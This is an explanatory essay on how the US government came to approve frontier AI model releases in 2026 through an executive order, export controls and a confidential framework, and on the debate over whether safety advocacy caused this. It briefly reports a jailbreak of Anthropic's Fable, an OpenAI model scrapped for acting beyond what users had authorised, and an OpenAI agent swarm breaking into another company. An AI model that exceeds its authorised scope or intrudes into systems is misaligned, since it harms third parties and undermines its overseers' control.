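# AI Safety Advocacy and Government Approval of AI Models Before Release

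## What model approval means, and how the United States came to practise it

In 2026 the United States government began to decide, one model at a time, when the most capable AI systems could go on general sale and who could use them before that, although Congress had passed no licensing law. Models at or near the highest level of capability at the time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers. Some critics say the government took on this role because of safety groups, the non-profit organisations and individual advocates who work to reduce severe risks from AI and had warned officials about them for years. Others answer that what the models could do by the spring of 2026 left officials little choice, and that opponents of regulation had left them no rules to apply. Saif Khan, a technology adviser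 in the Biden administration, made roughly this argument when he told Politico, in remarks that PYMNTS carried, that dismissiveness about the risks had meant "no preparatory work". *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left and right wanted the government to publish its review rules, and argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read them. Some critics go further and say that advocates, or the companies themselves, wanted government approval because it protects established firms.

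### Forms of approval

An approval regime is any arrangement, legal or informal, in which a developer needs a government's consent before releasing a model. Much AI regulation does not require such consent. Under a transparency rule, for example, a company must publish its safety plans or report incidents. The government can penalise the company for failing to do so, but cannot block a release.

Voluntary pre-release testing involves officials earlier. The developer gives government evaluators access to a model before its public release, under an agreement rather than a statute. Evaluators can report alarming findings to the developer and to their own superiors, but they have no formal power to block the release.

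Licensing is an approval regime set out in law. A statute authorises an agency to grant, refuse or withdraw licences, limits the grounds on which it may act, and usually allows an unsuccessful applicant to challenge the decision in court. In Washington in the spring of 2026, the shorthand for this was "an FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines.

De facto licensing is approval in practice without a licensing law. The developer waits for the government's consent because officials have asked or pressed it to wait, or because they could use a power created for another purpose against it. Officially, the company often stops its own release. The government either relies on other laws, such as export-control law, or has no legal authority, and the company may have no published standard to meet and no formal refusal to appeal.

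Voluntary testing and de facto licensing can look the same from outside, since in both a company shows officials a model and nobody cites a licensing statute. Testing is voluntary if a developer can decline it and still release on its own schedule without penalty. If the developer has good reason to expect that the government will find a way to stop or punish it for declining, the government's consent is a condition of release, and the arrangement is de facto licensing even if it is officially called voluntary.

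### From Biden's order to the draft of May 2026

The federal government's first demands on frontier developers were for information. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a law giving presidents powers over private industry for national defence. According to the law firm Freshfields's *Trump Executive Order on AI* (2026), developers of the models it covered had to keep the government informed about their training runs, security measures, model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and results from red-teaming (structured adversarial testing for flaws). Developers did not need anyone's consent to release a model, so the order most resembled a transparency rule, except that the reports went to officials and not to the public.

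President Donald Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). The Biden-era AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the Commerce Department, survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It continued to evaluate models, including those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI.

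In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. According to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers, across the major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations through a scheme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and patch holes in their own software. At this point, Anthropic itself decided who could use the model.

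The White House soon said it opposed Anthropic's plan to extend the preview to another 70 organisations. It cited national security, and also doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government, according to DeepLearning.AI's *US to evaluate upcoming models*. The objection was not binding by itself, but it was an early case in the Mythos affair of the government telling a developer who should not have a model.

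On 5 May the Commerce Department announced voluntary testing agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the agreements provide for government evaluation before public release and further assessment afterwards, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had renegotiated similar deals from 2024.

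An executive order was already in preparation. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made review mandatory. A version was ready by late May, and the White House had invited the heads of the leading companies to watch Trump sign it on 21 May, but he abruptly postponed the signing. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes the text he signed twelve days later as nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identifies two notable changes. The May draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it, and the signed order reduced this to 30, though some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order also gave the Secretary of Commerce a consulting role.

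### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. It opens with a refusal to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation" and acknowledges that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations". Most of section 2 is about defending government networks. The section also gives the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, working with other agencies and with any companies that choose to join.

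Section 3 contains the provisions on model release and gives the agencies 60 days to carry them out. Under 3(a) they must build a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service, makes that determination. Officials may share assessments with developers "as appropriate". A company therefore has no public threshold to check its model against, and the surest way to learn whether the model is covered is to ask the government.

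Under 3(b), the agencies must work with AI developers to design a voluntary framework. It would let developers consult the government on whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" who will get early access to the model.

Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". Many news reports, and several lawyers, misread them as a period before public release. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order does not define a trusted partner, limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, or set terms on which anyone else gets it. A developer could follow every step in section 3 and still not know when it might sell the model to the public.

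Under the widely quoted section 3(c), nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of AI models.

### The Fable directive and GPT-5.6

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Fable was essentially the company's Mythos 5 model with safeguards added, while Mythos 5 itself remained available only to selected organisations. Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. According to the law firm HSF Kramer,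 in *License to model* (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Export controls restrict what may leave the country or reach foreigners, and the Commerce Department administers them through its Bureau of Industry and Security. In AI, the department had mostly applied them to chips and computing hardware. HSF Kramer calls the directive the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, and connects it with the bureau's growing use of "is informed" letters, in which it tells a named company that a particular product now requires a licence. The directive allowed American citizens to keep using Fable, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody, including Americans.

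Within two weeks, OpenAI also limited a release, saying the government had requested it. On 26 June the company previewed its GPT-5.6 series to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that the company had planned open access and called the change "bad news". Hours later Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of Mythos 5 to vetted users, as AsiaOne reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

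The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and users regained access the next day. The department dropped its licence requirement after the company agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* cites reports of a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, saying that these included collaborating with the government on future releases and notifying it of malicious activity. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for GPT-5.6, and the general release followed on 9 July.

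### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse Trump ordered in June, opened on 14 July as a joint project of the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. In *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, Gold (2026) quotes a senior official who said that companies and agencies were wasting effort by scanning for the same flaws, and that Gold Eagle would check reported vulnerabilities and put government and industry engineers to work on the worst of them. The White House would not name the participating companies.

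Three days later, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the government was taking over from Anthropic and OpenAI in choosing who receives new frontier models. According to one of CNBC's sources, as relayed in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House would also use Gold Eagle to decide which companies got access. A White House official disputed this, telling CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that nobody in government approves their releases. Section 2(d) of the order, which created the clearinghouse, doesn't mention access to models; the nearest provision is the invitation in 3(b) to select partners jointly. The claim about Gold Eagle therefore rests on anonymous sources, although the government had plainly taken part in choosing who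 received Mythos 5 in June.

The voluntary framework under 3(b) was due at the start of August. On 3 August a White House official said that it was complete but declined to describe it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order classifies the benchmarks and the threshold but not the framework, which observers had expected to read. The official said that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" a document to everyone just because it was unclassified. The next day White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller ones. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see it.

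Going by the order, the framework probably sets out how a developer finds out whether a model is covered, what confidentiality and security rules bind the government while it has the model, and how partners are chosen. Its terms are not public. The Information reported in *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* that by September companies were competing for trusted-partner status without knowing how the government awarded it. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders could not tell about it, including which models it covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

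### Whether the system is voluntary

The text of the order supports the White House's position. Three days after the signing, Freshfields told clients that the order imposed no new obligations on developers and that nobody had to engage with the government before releasing a model. Just Security adds that the order invokes no statute, and that a permitting scheme without one would quickly fail in court.

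Section 3(c) is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing that Freshfields takes it to be. It only bars reading section 3 as a source of authority for licensing. Powers that come from elsewhere are unaffected, and section 5 expressly preserves each department's existing legal authority. Section 5 also denies that the order creates any right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not rely on 3(c) in court. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the events of June a stark contradiction of the order. They contradict its spirit, but a Commerce directive under export-control law is compatible with its text.

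Because of that gap, people who speak of de facto licensing argue from what happens in practice, though some used the term before there was much practice to cite. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, called the scheme a de facto mandatory licensing requirement as soon as the order appeared. An analyst at the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had predicted the same and claimed vindication on 26 June in *What Should Be Done* (2026), when Fable was off the market and GPT-5.6 was limited to a few customers. That forecast deserves more weight than a label applied after the event. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, found the GPT-5.6 case more telling than the Fable directive. The directive alone might have been a quarrel with one company, since the Defense Department was already in litigation with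 Anthropic over its designation as a supply-chain risk, but OpenAI was also waiting for the government and had no such quarrel with it.

The Center for American Progress says that no single step amounts to a licence, but that the directive of 12 June served as an implicit threat to every later release. It adds that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to its rival. HSF Kramer's lawyers similarly argue that the framework may be voluntary on its face, but that the prospect of sudden export controls makes it risky to stay out.

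The request to OpenAI clearly changed what happened, because Altman said so, but whether the company could have refused is harder to establish. OpenAI gave its own reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about what GPT-5.6 might do in combination with other tools. No public document shows officials threatening the company, and nobody launched anyway to see how the government would respond. Lutnick's "approve" fits badly with the later statement that the government provides no approvals, but Fable was under a legal restriction, and an official lifting one might naturally use the word. Anthropic negotiated rather than sue. Legion, a legal technology company, did sue, because its Canadian staff had lost access to the models.

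Even so, de facto licensing is the better description of June and July. The government used a power made for other purposes to take one developer's model off the market, and let it return after the developer gave undertakings. The next developer held its model back when asked and released it when officials agreed. A third company would be imprudent to treat the government's consent as optional. Companies may have had reasons to welcome the arrangement, as Just Security argues, but a system can require permission even if the firms in it welcome it.

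Critics who agree on little else complain that nobody outside the government knows what it requires. The Foundation for American Innovation's analyst doubted that the administration itself knew what would satisfy it. Khan called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". A licensing statute would at least have required a written standard. The Center for American Progress points out that without such a statute, a president could secretly admit one political party to the circle of trusted partners before an election and leave out the other. The case is hypothetical, but nothing in the published text would prevent it.

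### The position in December 2026

The administration's most visible step in the autumn moved away from approval. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment through internal controls, have an internal team check that those controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to receive the reports. The accord does not require government consent for any release. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". It carries no penalties and leaves open who will choose the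 auditors and what standard they will apply, as NDTV Profit observed in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

On 3 December officials met the signatories to set dates. CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* that the companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor in place by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date.

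Releases in November looked more ordinary than those in June. OpenAI had scrapped one update, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September because the model did not reliably stay within the scope of what users had authorised, and it launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) attributes the delay to the company and does not mention a government hold. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, the new model had cyber capabilities comparable to those that OpenAI had confined to vetted security teams only two weeks earlier. This does not show that officials had stepped back, because a review under the framework would be confidential and outsiders might not be able to tell whether a model had been through one.

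The United States ends the year with no licensing law, although members of Congress have introduced bills on frontier AI. The June order remains in force, along with a classified threshold and a framework that only the participating companies have read. The Commerce Department still has the export-control power it used in June and has not said when it would use it again.

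## The view that safety warnings brought approval about

The limits on GPT-5.6 set off a public quarrel about who was to blame for them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz devoted the second half of a long post, *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* (2026), to this "blame game" and advised most readers to skip it. People who blame safety warnings make three charges, which often appear together but need different evidence. The first is that the warnings frightened officials into acting. The second is that people who demand government action for years share responsibility for the action they get, even when officials carry it out badly. The third is that safety groups had the money and talent to prepare release standards for a government to adopt, but failed to do so.

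### Causing regulation and causing its bad form

Making a government regulate when it otherwise would not have is different from making it regulate in a worse way than it otherwise would have, for instance in secret or customer by customer. A person can do either without doing the other. If officials would have stepped in after Mythos whatever anyone had said about AI in the years before, then advocates did not cause the regulation, but they may still have caused its bad form by leaving officials with nothing to work from. If the advocates' warnings did persuade the White House to act, but it then ignored a good draft standard, then they caused the regulation and someone else caused its bad form.

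The charge about fright concerns why the government acted at all, while the charge about standards concerns how it acted and could be true even if no official had ever heard a warning. A critic who makes both charges should explain why advocates would have enough influence to alarm the White House but too little to get a standard adopted. One possible explanation is that a warning can change an official's mind in a single meeting, whereas a standard needs agreement among agencies and companies, and often in Congress.

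### Whether warnings frightened officials

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who backed Trump in 2024, claimed in posts in June 2026 that safety warnings had frightened officials into requiring approval. Other critics blame Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who they say alarmed officials about Mythos. Andreessen's better-known argument, from 2023, is a separate one about motives, that sincere campaigners give cover to firms that profit from regulation.

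The case against Amodei is easier to make because so much of it is on the record. In July 2023 he told the Senate that open-source models were going down "a very dangerous path", according to Tech Trenches' *Dario Altman*. The timeline of Anthropic's later troubles in Stan (2026), *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*, begins with a 19,000-word warning essay and ends six months later with the White House shutting down Fable. In April Anthropic presented Mythos as too dangerous to sell openly, and in the week it released Fable it called for governments to regulate such models at least as seriously as cars, airplanes and drugs, according to Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark*. The export-control directive came on the Friday of that week.

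Alberto concludes from this history that "Anthropic got what they wanted" in *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today*, a newsletter essay on the GPT-5.6 limits. He thinks Anthropic's own decision to withhold Mythos Preview inspired the government. This strengthens his charge, because a company that turns away customers loses money, which gives officials better evidence of danger than an essay could. Project Glasswing also gave officials a scheme to copy, and the June preview of GPT-5.6, with its short list of partners, looked much like it with government approval added. Tech Trenches extends the blame to Sam Altman and says that both men received "the exact regime they had spent years asking for".

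Both essays blame companies, however, and most safety groups are not companies. The groups had warned of catastrophe for years, and for most of that time they did not persuade the Trump administration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that three days after revoking Biden's order, Trump signed another that effectively ended safety-testing requirements. Warnings that were already familiar in January 2025 cannot by themselves explain a reversal in the spring of 2026. The broader message had still not persuaded Trump by September, when he dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). If warnings did frighten the government, they were probably one developer's specific warnings about cyberattacks.

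Trump may not have needed safety warnings to make him afraid of AI. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) reprints a July 2024 podcast in which Ben Horowitz, Andreessen's business partner, described a recent dinner with Trump. Horowitz said Trump told him that AI was "very scary" but that America had to win because a world in which China won would be very bad, a view Horowitz found insightful.

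If the charge is right, officials should have acted against models whose makers had raised the alarm and left other models alone. They should also have come away from conversations with Amodei more worried. The events of June fit neither prediction well. Officials intervened over GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had meant to release openly, because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, as a source told Axios in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes.

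The Fable case is odder, because Amodei, the man accused of frightening officials, was trying to calm them during the government's most drastic intervention of the year. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, the administration acted over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which it had learned about from Amazon. When officials telephoned Amodei, he did not shut the model down but tried to explain why he saw no need to. They complained afterwards that he had not taken the matter seriously enough.

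This doesn't refute the charge. By the same account, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to "fix this code", and the demonstration turned up weaknesses that two models already in use, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could easily find. A government that reacts so strongly to such a minor finding may well have been told for months to expect the worst. Mowshowitz thought the shutdown was a blunder, so his description of the jailbreak is unflattering to the officials, but if it is roughly right, it is better evidence for the charge than anything in Amodei's essays. It is also possible that officials with few technical staff would have overreacted without the warnings. A record of what officials had seen before each decision, whether essays and testimony or test results and a call from Amazon, would distinguish the two explanations.

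Even if safety warnings did bring approval about, it does not follow that anyone did wrong by giving them. Mowshowitz describes part of the quarrel as a claim that things would be better "if people stopped speaking truth", and the jibe has some force, since true warnings are meant to move governments to act. A critic who blames the people who gave the warnings must also show either that they exaggerated or that they could have foreseen a bad response and done something about it.

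### Achiam's argument

Joshua Achiam, then at OpenAI, took up that second possibility. His argument is more careful than the charge about fright, and it does not depend on anybody having been frightened. Set out in order, it needs the following steps:

1. For years, safety advocates demanded that governments act on frontier models.
2. The United States government has now acted.
3. People who demand government action share responsibility for the action they get, even when it is done badly.
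4. Safety groups had enough money and talent to prepare release standards that a government could adopt.
5. They did not prepare them, as compute thresholds and the fight over SB 1047 show.
6. Without such standards, officials had to improvise.

The first three steps support the conclusion that advocates share responsibility for approval as it now exists. The other three support the narrower conclusion that advocates are partly to blame for its bad form. A reader can accept either half of the argument and reject the other.

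Nobody disputes that advocates demanded action, but it is less clear that they demanded government approval before release. Andrew Curran, whom Mowshowitz quotes, disagreed with people who called the GPT-5.6 limits a victory for safety. He argued that the limits slow the release of models but not their training, so the gap between what the companies have and what the public can use will keep widening. The limits are hardly a success for advocates who fear the building of dangerous systems, though they come closer to one for those who mainly feared criminals getting hold of such systems.

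The principle that those who demand action share responsibility for it is partly right but too broad. Anyone who asks for state power to be used knows that the next government will have it too, and that officials rarely carry out a policy as it was designed. An advocate who in 2023 pictured only a competent and friendly agency had not thought carefully enough. But if residents campaign for years for a speed limit and the mayor responds by deciding each morning who may drive, it would be strange to hold them responsible merely because they wanted something done about traffic. They would be responsible if they could have foreseen the mayor's response and neglected a chance to limit his discretion. AI safety advocates could have limited the government's discretion by having a standard ready, so this narrower principle depends on the charge about standards.

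It also applies to people Achiam was not criticizing. Andreessen and Horowitz campaigned for the president who then restricted the models, and in Techdirt, Mike Masnick blames them for the restrictions. In the podcast that Masnick reprints, Horowitz described the policy he wanted: "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them." A government that follows that advice will write its rules during an emergency.

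Achiam's principle about responsibility has consequences that can be checked, although it can't be tested as a forecast can. If advocates share responsibility in the way Achiam says, the June measures should resemble what the advocates had asked for, and the advocates should have been slow to disown them. But Mowshowitz, who favours regulation, called ad hoc and politicised decisions "maximally Not The Way" as soon as the GPT-5.6 request became known. In the same post he was glad that the previous policy of doing nothing had ended. He welcomed regulation but rejected its form, and Achiam's principle can't account for that position unless it is revised.

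### Whether there was a standard to adopt

Adrien Ecoffet replied to Achiam that the advocates had at least tried, while others were indifferent or hostile. This is a fair point about blame. Plenty of parties failed to prepare release standards, including the companies and the government itself, and it would be unreasonable to single out the one group that was working on the problem. The reply is a weaker defence of what the advocates produced, because people can try for years and produce the wrong thing. Achiam could therefore agree with Ecoffet and still think the money was badly spent.

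Whether it was badly spent depends partly on the merits of compute thresholds, rules that apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Biden's 2023 order set one at 10^26 operations. Yo Shavit defended such thresholds against Achiam. An advantage of thresholds is that a developer knows roughly how much computation it will use before training starts, so a rule can apply before the model exists, and a small company can tell at once that it is exempt. Tests of capability come later and are easier to manipulate. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, said companies could try to "game" any benchmarks that regulation relied on.

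But a compute threshold only identifies the models that deserve attention. In June, officials needed to know whether Fable was fit for release, and a threshold could not show that. Everybody already agreed that Fable was a frontier model. The dispute was over whether its willingness to repair insecure code counted as a defect, and what Anthropic would have to change before the model could return. Mowshowitz thought the demand to fix the jailbreak was impossible to meet, because a model that can write secure code can also find the holes in insecure code. A standard based on how much a new model added to what attackers could already do with older ones might have settled the matter quickly, which no compute threshold could have done. Achiam has the stronger argument on this point, at least if compute thresholds were the advocates' main proposal.

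Events since then have mostly followed the same pattern. The June order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities and doesn't mention training compute. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) set out OpenAI's request for mandatory national safety rules, which would also be "capability-based".

SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, is harder to count as wasted effort. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, now says that rejecting it was a mistake, and so do some safety experts and a former OpenAI employee, who told Mission Local that it would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. These people are not neutral. But SB 53, the law Newsom signed a year later, kept transparency requirements and dropped SB 1047's mandatory third-party auditors, and Newsom's own officials say it was not triggered when OpenAI disclosed in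 the summer of 2026 that a swarm of its AI agents had broken into another company. Requiring outside auditors would have given someone other than the developer or the White House a duty to judge whether safeguards were good enough, though it would not have set a standard for release.

Another reply is that people had proposed standards but nobody had agreed on one. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, has made a version of it. If it is right, the fifth step of Achiam's argument fails, because standards can be prepared without being adopted. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills up to June 2026, offers some support. It found that the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice had become law. This suggests opposition more than a lack of prepared standards, but a bill can also fail because it is badly drafted,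 and the comparison does not separate the two causes.

Even the best drafting might not have produced agreement. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz complains that some opponents objected to a bipartisan federal bill because a regulator might later change its thresholds to cover open models, which anyone can download and run. He thinks they wanted a law that would address catastrophic risk without ever stopping anyone from publishing such a model, and that no law can do both. His opponents would say that they had good reason to distrust the regulator, and more reason after June.

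If the charge about standards is right, the government would have improvised less with a usable standard. This administration's conduct gives some reason to doubt that. It acted against Fable only ten days after ordering its agencies to build a process for assessing models, although CAISI was already testing such models. Since officials didn't wait for their own standard, they might not have used anyone else's. But a standard that was ready in May could have gone into the order itself, and Anthropic could then have cited it when officials called. That might not have prevented the directive, but it would have made the directive harder to defend.

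### Leicht's warning about salience

Anton Leicht, a fellow at Carnegie who writes on the politics of AI, made a related criticism of advocates before the events of June. In September 2025 he published an essay called "Don't Build An AI Safety Movement". He returned to the subject in *Seductive Salience* on 29 April 2026, the week the press reported the White House's objection to wider access to Mythos. There he criticizes the theory, common among advocates, that if more voters care about AI, politicians will take an interest and better policy will follow.

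Leicht thinks this gets the effect of salience, the prominence of an issue in politics, backwards. Once voters care a lot about some aspect of AI, policy on it becomes volatile and is no longer decided on its merits. Politicians fit a new issue into the argument they were already making, so a critic of corporations will use AI as another argument against them. The success of that message then depends on how voters feel about the economy or the politician, which nobody in AI policy controls. Leicht's example is the bill that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez took up after safety advocates had courted them. He considers it incoherent and thinks it has almost no chance of passing.

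Leicht allows that some causes need public support. Large-scale redistribution after job losses would never pass without public pressure, and a loose coalition can be very good at blocking policies, as the defeats of federal moratoria on state AI laws showed. He puts frontier safety in a different class, where the second-best policy may be worse than none. He wrote that heavy-handed rules would tend to push the use of models inside the companies and weaken democratic control over them, which is close to what Curran described two months later. He therefore sees drawing public attention to frontier safety as a gamble that widens the range of possible outcomes, though he concedes that it may be rational for people who believe catastrophe is likely. He also tells the industry that by refusing every compromise it drives advocates to take that gamble.

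Alexander McCoy objected to this outlook. He sees in AI circles an "anti-politics" that lacks faith in democracy and in ordinary people's ability to understand their own interests, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, which printed his view alongside Leicht's. Leicht anticipated the objection in his essay, answering that elected representatives are entitled to attempt a solution first and be judged on it afterwards. But McCoy's criticism does apply to one of Leicht's premises, that the public will grasp that AI is risky but misunderstand how.

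Leicht's theory predicts that AI policy will swing with public moods that have little to do with AI. The bills in Congress may yet prove him right, but the June decisions fit the theory badly. A small number of officials made them in response to reports about security, with no sign that they were following the polls. The issue stayed out of public debate, as Leicht would have wanted, yet the policy was still erratic, which counts against his hope that keeping an issue quiet leaves room for precision. His own later explanation, in the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, leaves advocates out. He attributes the government's moves to "innocuous lab decisions and mad executive scrambles", and expects state control to advance because states are powerful and the security risks are real.

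## The view that capable models and missing rules brought approval about

Other observers point first to what the models could do by the spring of 2026. The day after Trump signed the June order, Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* that sufficiently capable models force a national-security response from any government, even one that took office promising not to regulate. He and others add that the response was clumsy because opponents of regulation had left officials without a law, a threshold or enough expert staff.

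### Why capable models would force a response

Hashim writes that for years the safety case for regulation was that models would one day be powerful enough to threaten national security, and governments would then need rules for them. He argues that the loudest opponents assumed this day would never come, so their whole argument collapsed when Mythos arrived. He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who had long dismissed AI risk but then urged Congress to address catastrophic risk, and a pro-industry political fund that began to endorse regulation.

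Hashim overstates the collapse. Mythos disproved only the forecast that no model would be dangerous enough to need special rules. Hashim also quotes Andreessen's warning that regulating frontier AI would "impose tyranny". Someone who shares that fear can accept that Mythos is dangerous and still think the state is more dangerous, and the events of June gave them new evidence for that view.

Dean Ball, the Foundation for American Innovation analyst who had forecast de facto licensing, reached a similar view in his essay of 26 June. He writes that "the fundamental reality of AI progress" drove the administration's actions, and that Andreessen is wrong to blame people who saw the risks coming. He recalls that for three years people in AI policy had discussed raising awareness early so that the government would not overreact when the risks appeared. Ball had worked in Trump's White House, where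 he contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan. A week before the essay, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that OpenAI was hiring him as head of strategic futures, and the essay opens with a notice that nothing in it is an official or unofficial view of OpenAI.

People with quite different views of the policy agree with him about Mythos. The Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) calls the June order "schizophrenic" but says the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities undoubtedly inspired it. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and chips in the Biden administration, told Schneider in *Emergency Pod* (2026) that the release of Mythos had caused a "sea change" in Washington.

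Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it rests largely on timing. Mythos and Anthropic's warnings about it arrived together, so a policy change soon afterwards could have been a response to either. It matters more that officials could examine the model themselves. Transformer noted that by the start of May, NSA staff were testing Mythos and were reportedly impressed by how quickly it searched for security flaws. They therefore did not have to rely on Anthropic to know that the model could find such flaws.

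Even if Anthropic had stayed silent, the government would probably have faced the problem before long. The security technologist Schneier (2026), in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves*, advises readers to assume that other frontier models are at most a few months behind and open-source models less than a year. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, similarly said that AI had a "cyber" problem rather than a "Mythos" problem. If they are right, officials would have encountered the same capability later in 2026 from another company, which might have said less about it.

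### Whether a response was inevitable

The claim that capable models make government action inevitable is hard to refute. Any intervention seems to confirm it, and if officials do nothing, its defenders can say the models are not yet capable enough. Testing the claim would require specifying in advance how capable a model must be before a government is bound to act.

GPT-5.5 is the closest thing to a test of this view. In *Leviathan Waking*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball recalls that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the model in the spring as about as capable as Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it broadly available. It stayed on sale while officials were trying to limit access to Mythos. If Sacks was right about its abilities, a model of that class reached the public without a comparable government response. Sacks had a reason to exaggerate, because he had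 been playing Mythos down for weeks. But nobody has published the threshold that separates GPT-5.5 from "Mythos-like" capability, and without one, "sufficiently capable" may come to mean only that the government reacted.

The claim that any administration would have acted has better support. The Trump administration was about as unlikely to regulate AI as any the country could have elected, and Hashim reasonably argues that if even these officials intervened, others would have too. But many of them were not the people who had opposed regulation a year earlier. *AI: The White House's policy pivot*, in The Week, lists three causes of the shift: Mythos, new AI rules in other countries, and Sacks's removal as adviser in March, which deprived Silicon Valley of a route to the president. Ball also says that most of the people now making the decisions had not been involved in AI policy a year before.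 Mythos appeared just as opponents of regulation were losing influence in the White House, so we cannot infer from the reversal how much effect the model would have had if they had kept that influence.

Who holds office also affects when a government responds. Biden's officials demanded safety information from developers in 2023, long before any model had done what Mythos did. An administration willing to act on forecasts will move earlier and may have more time to draft rules.

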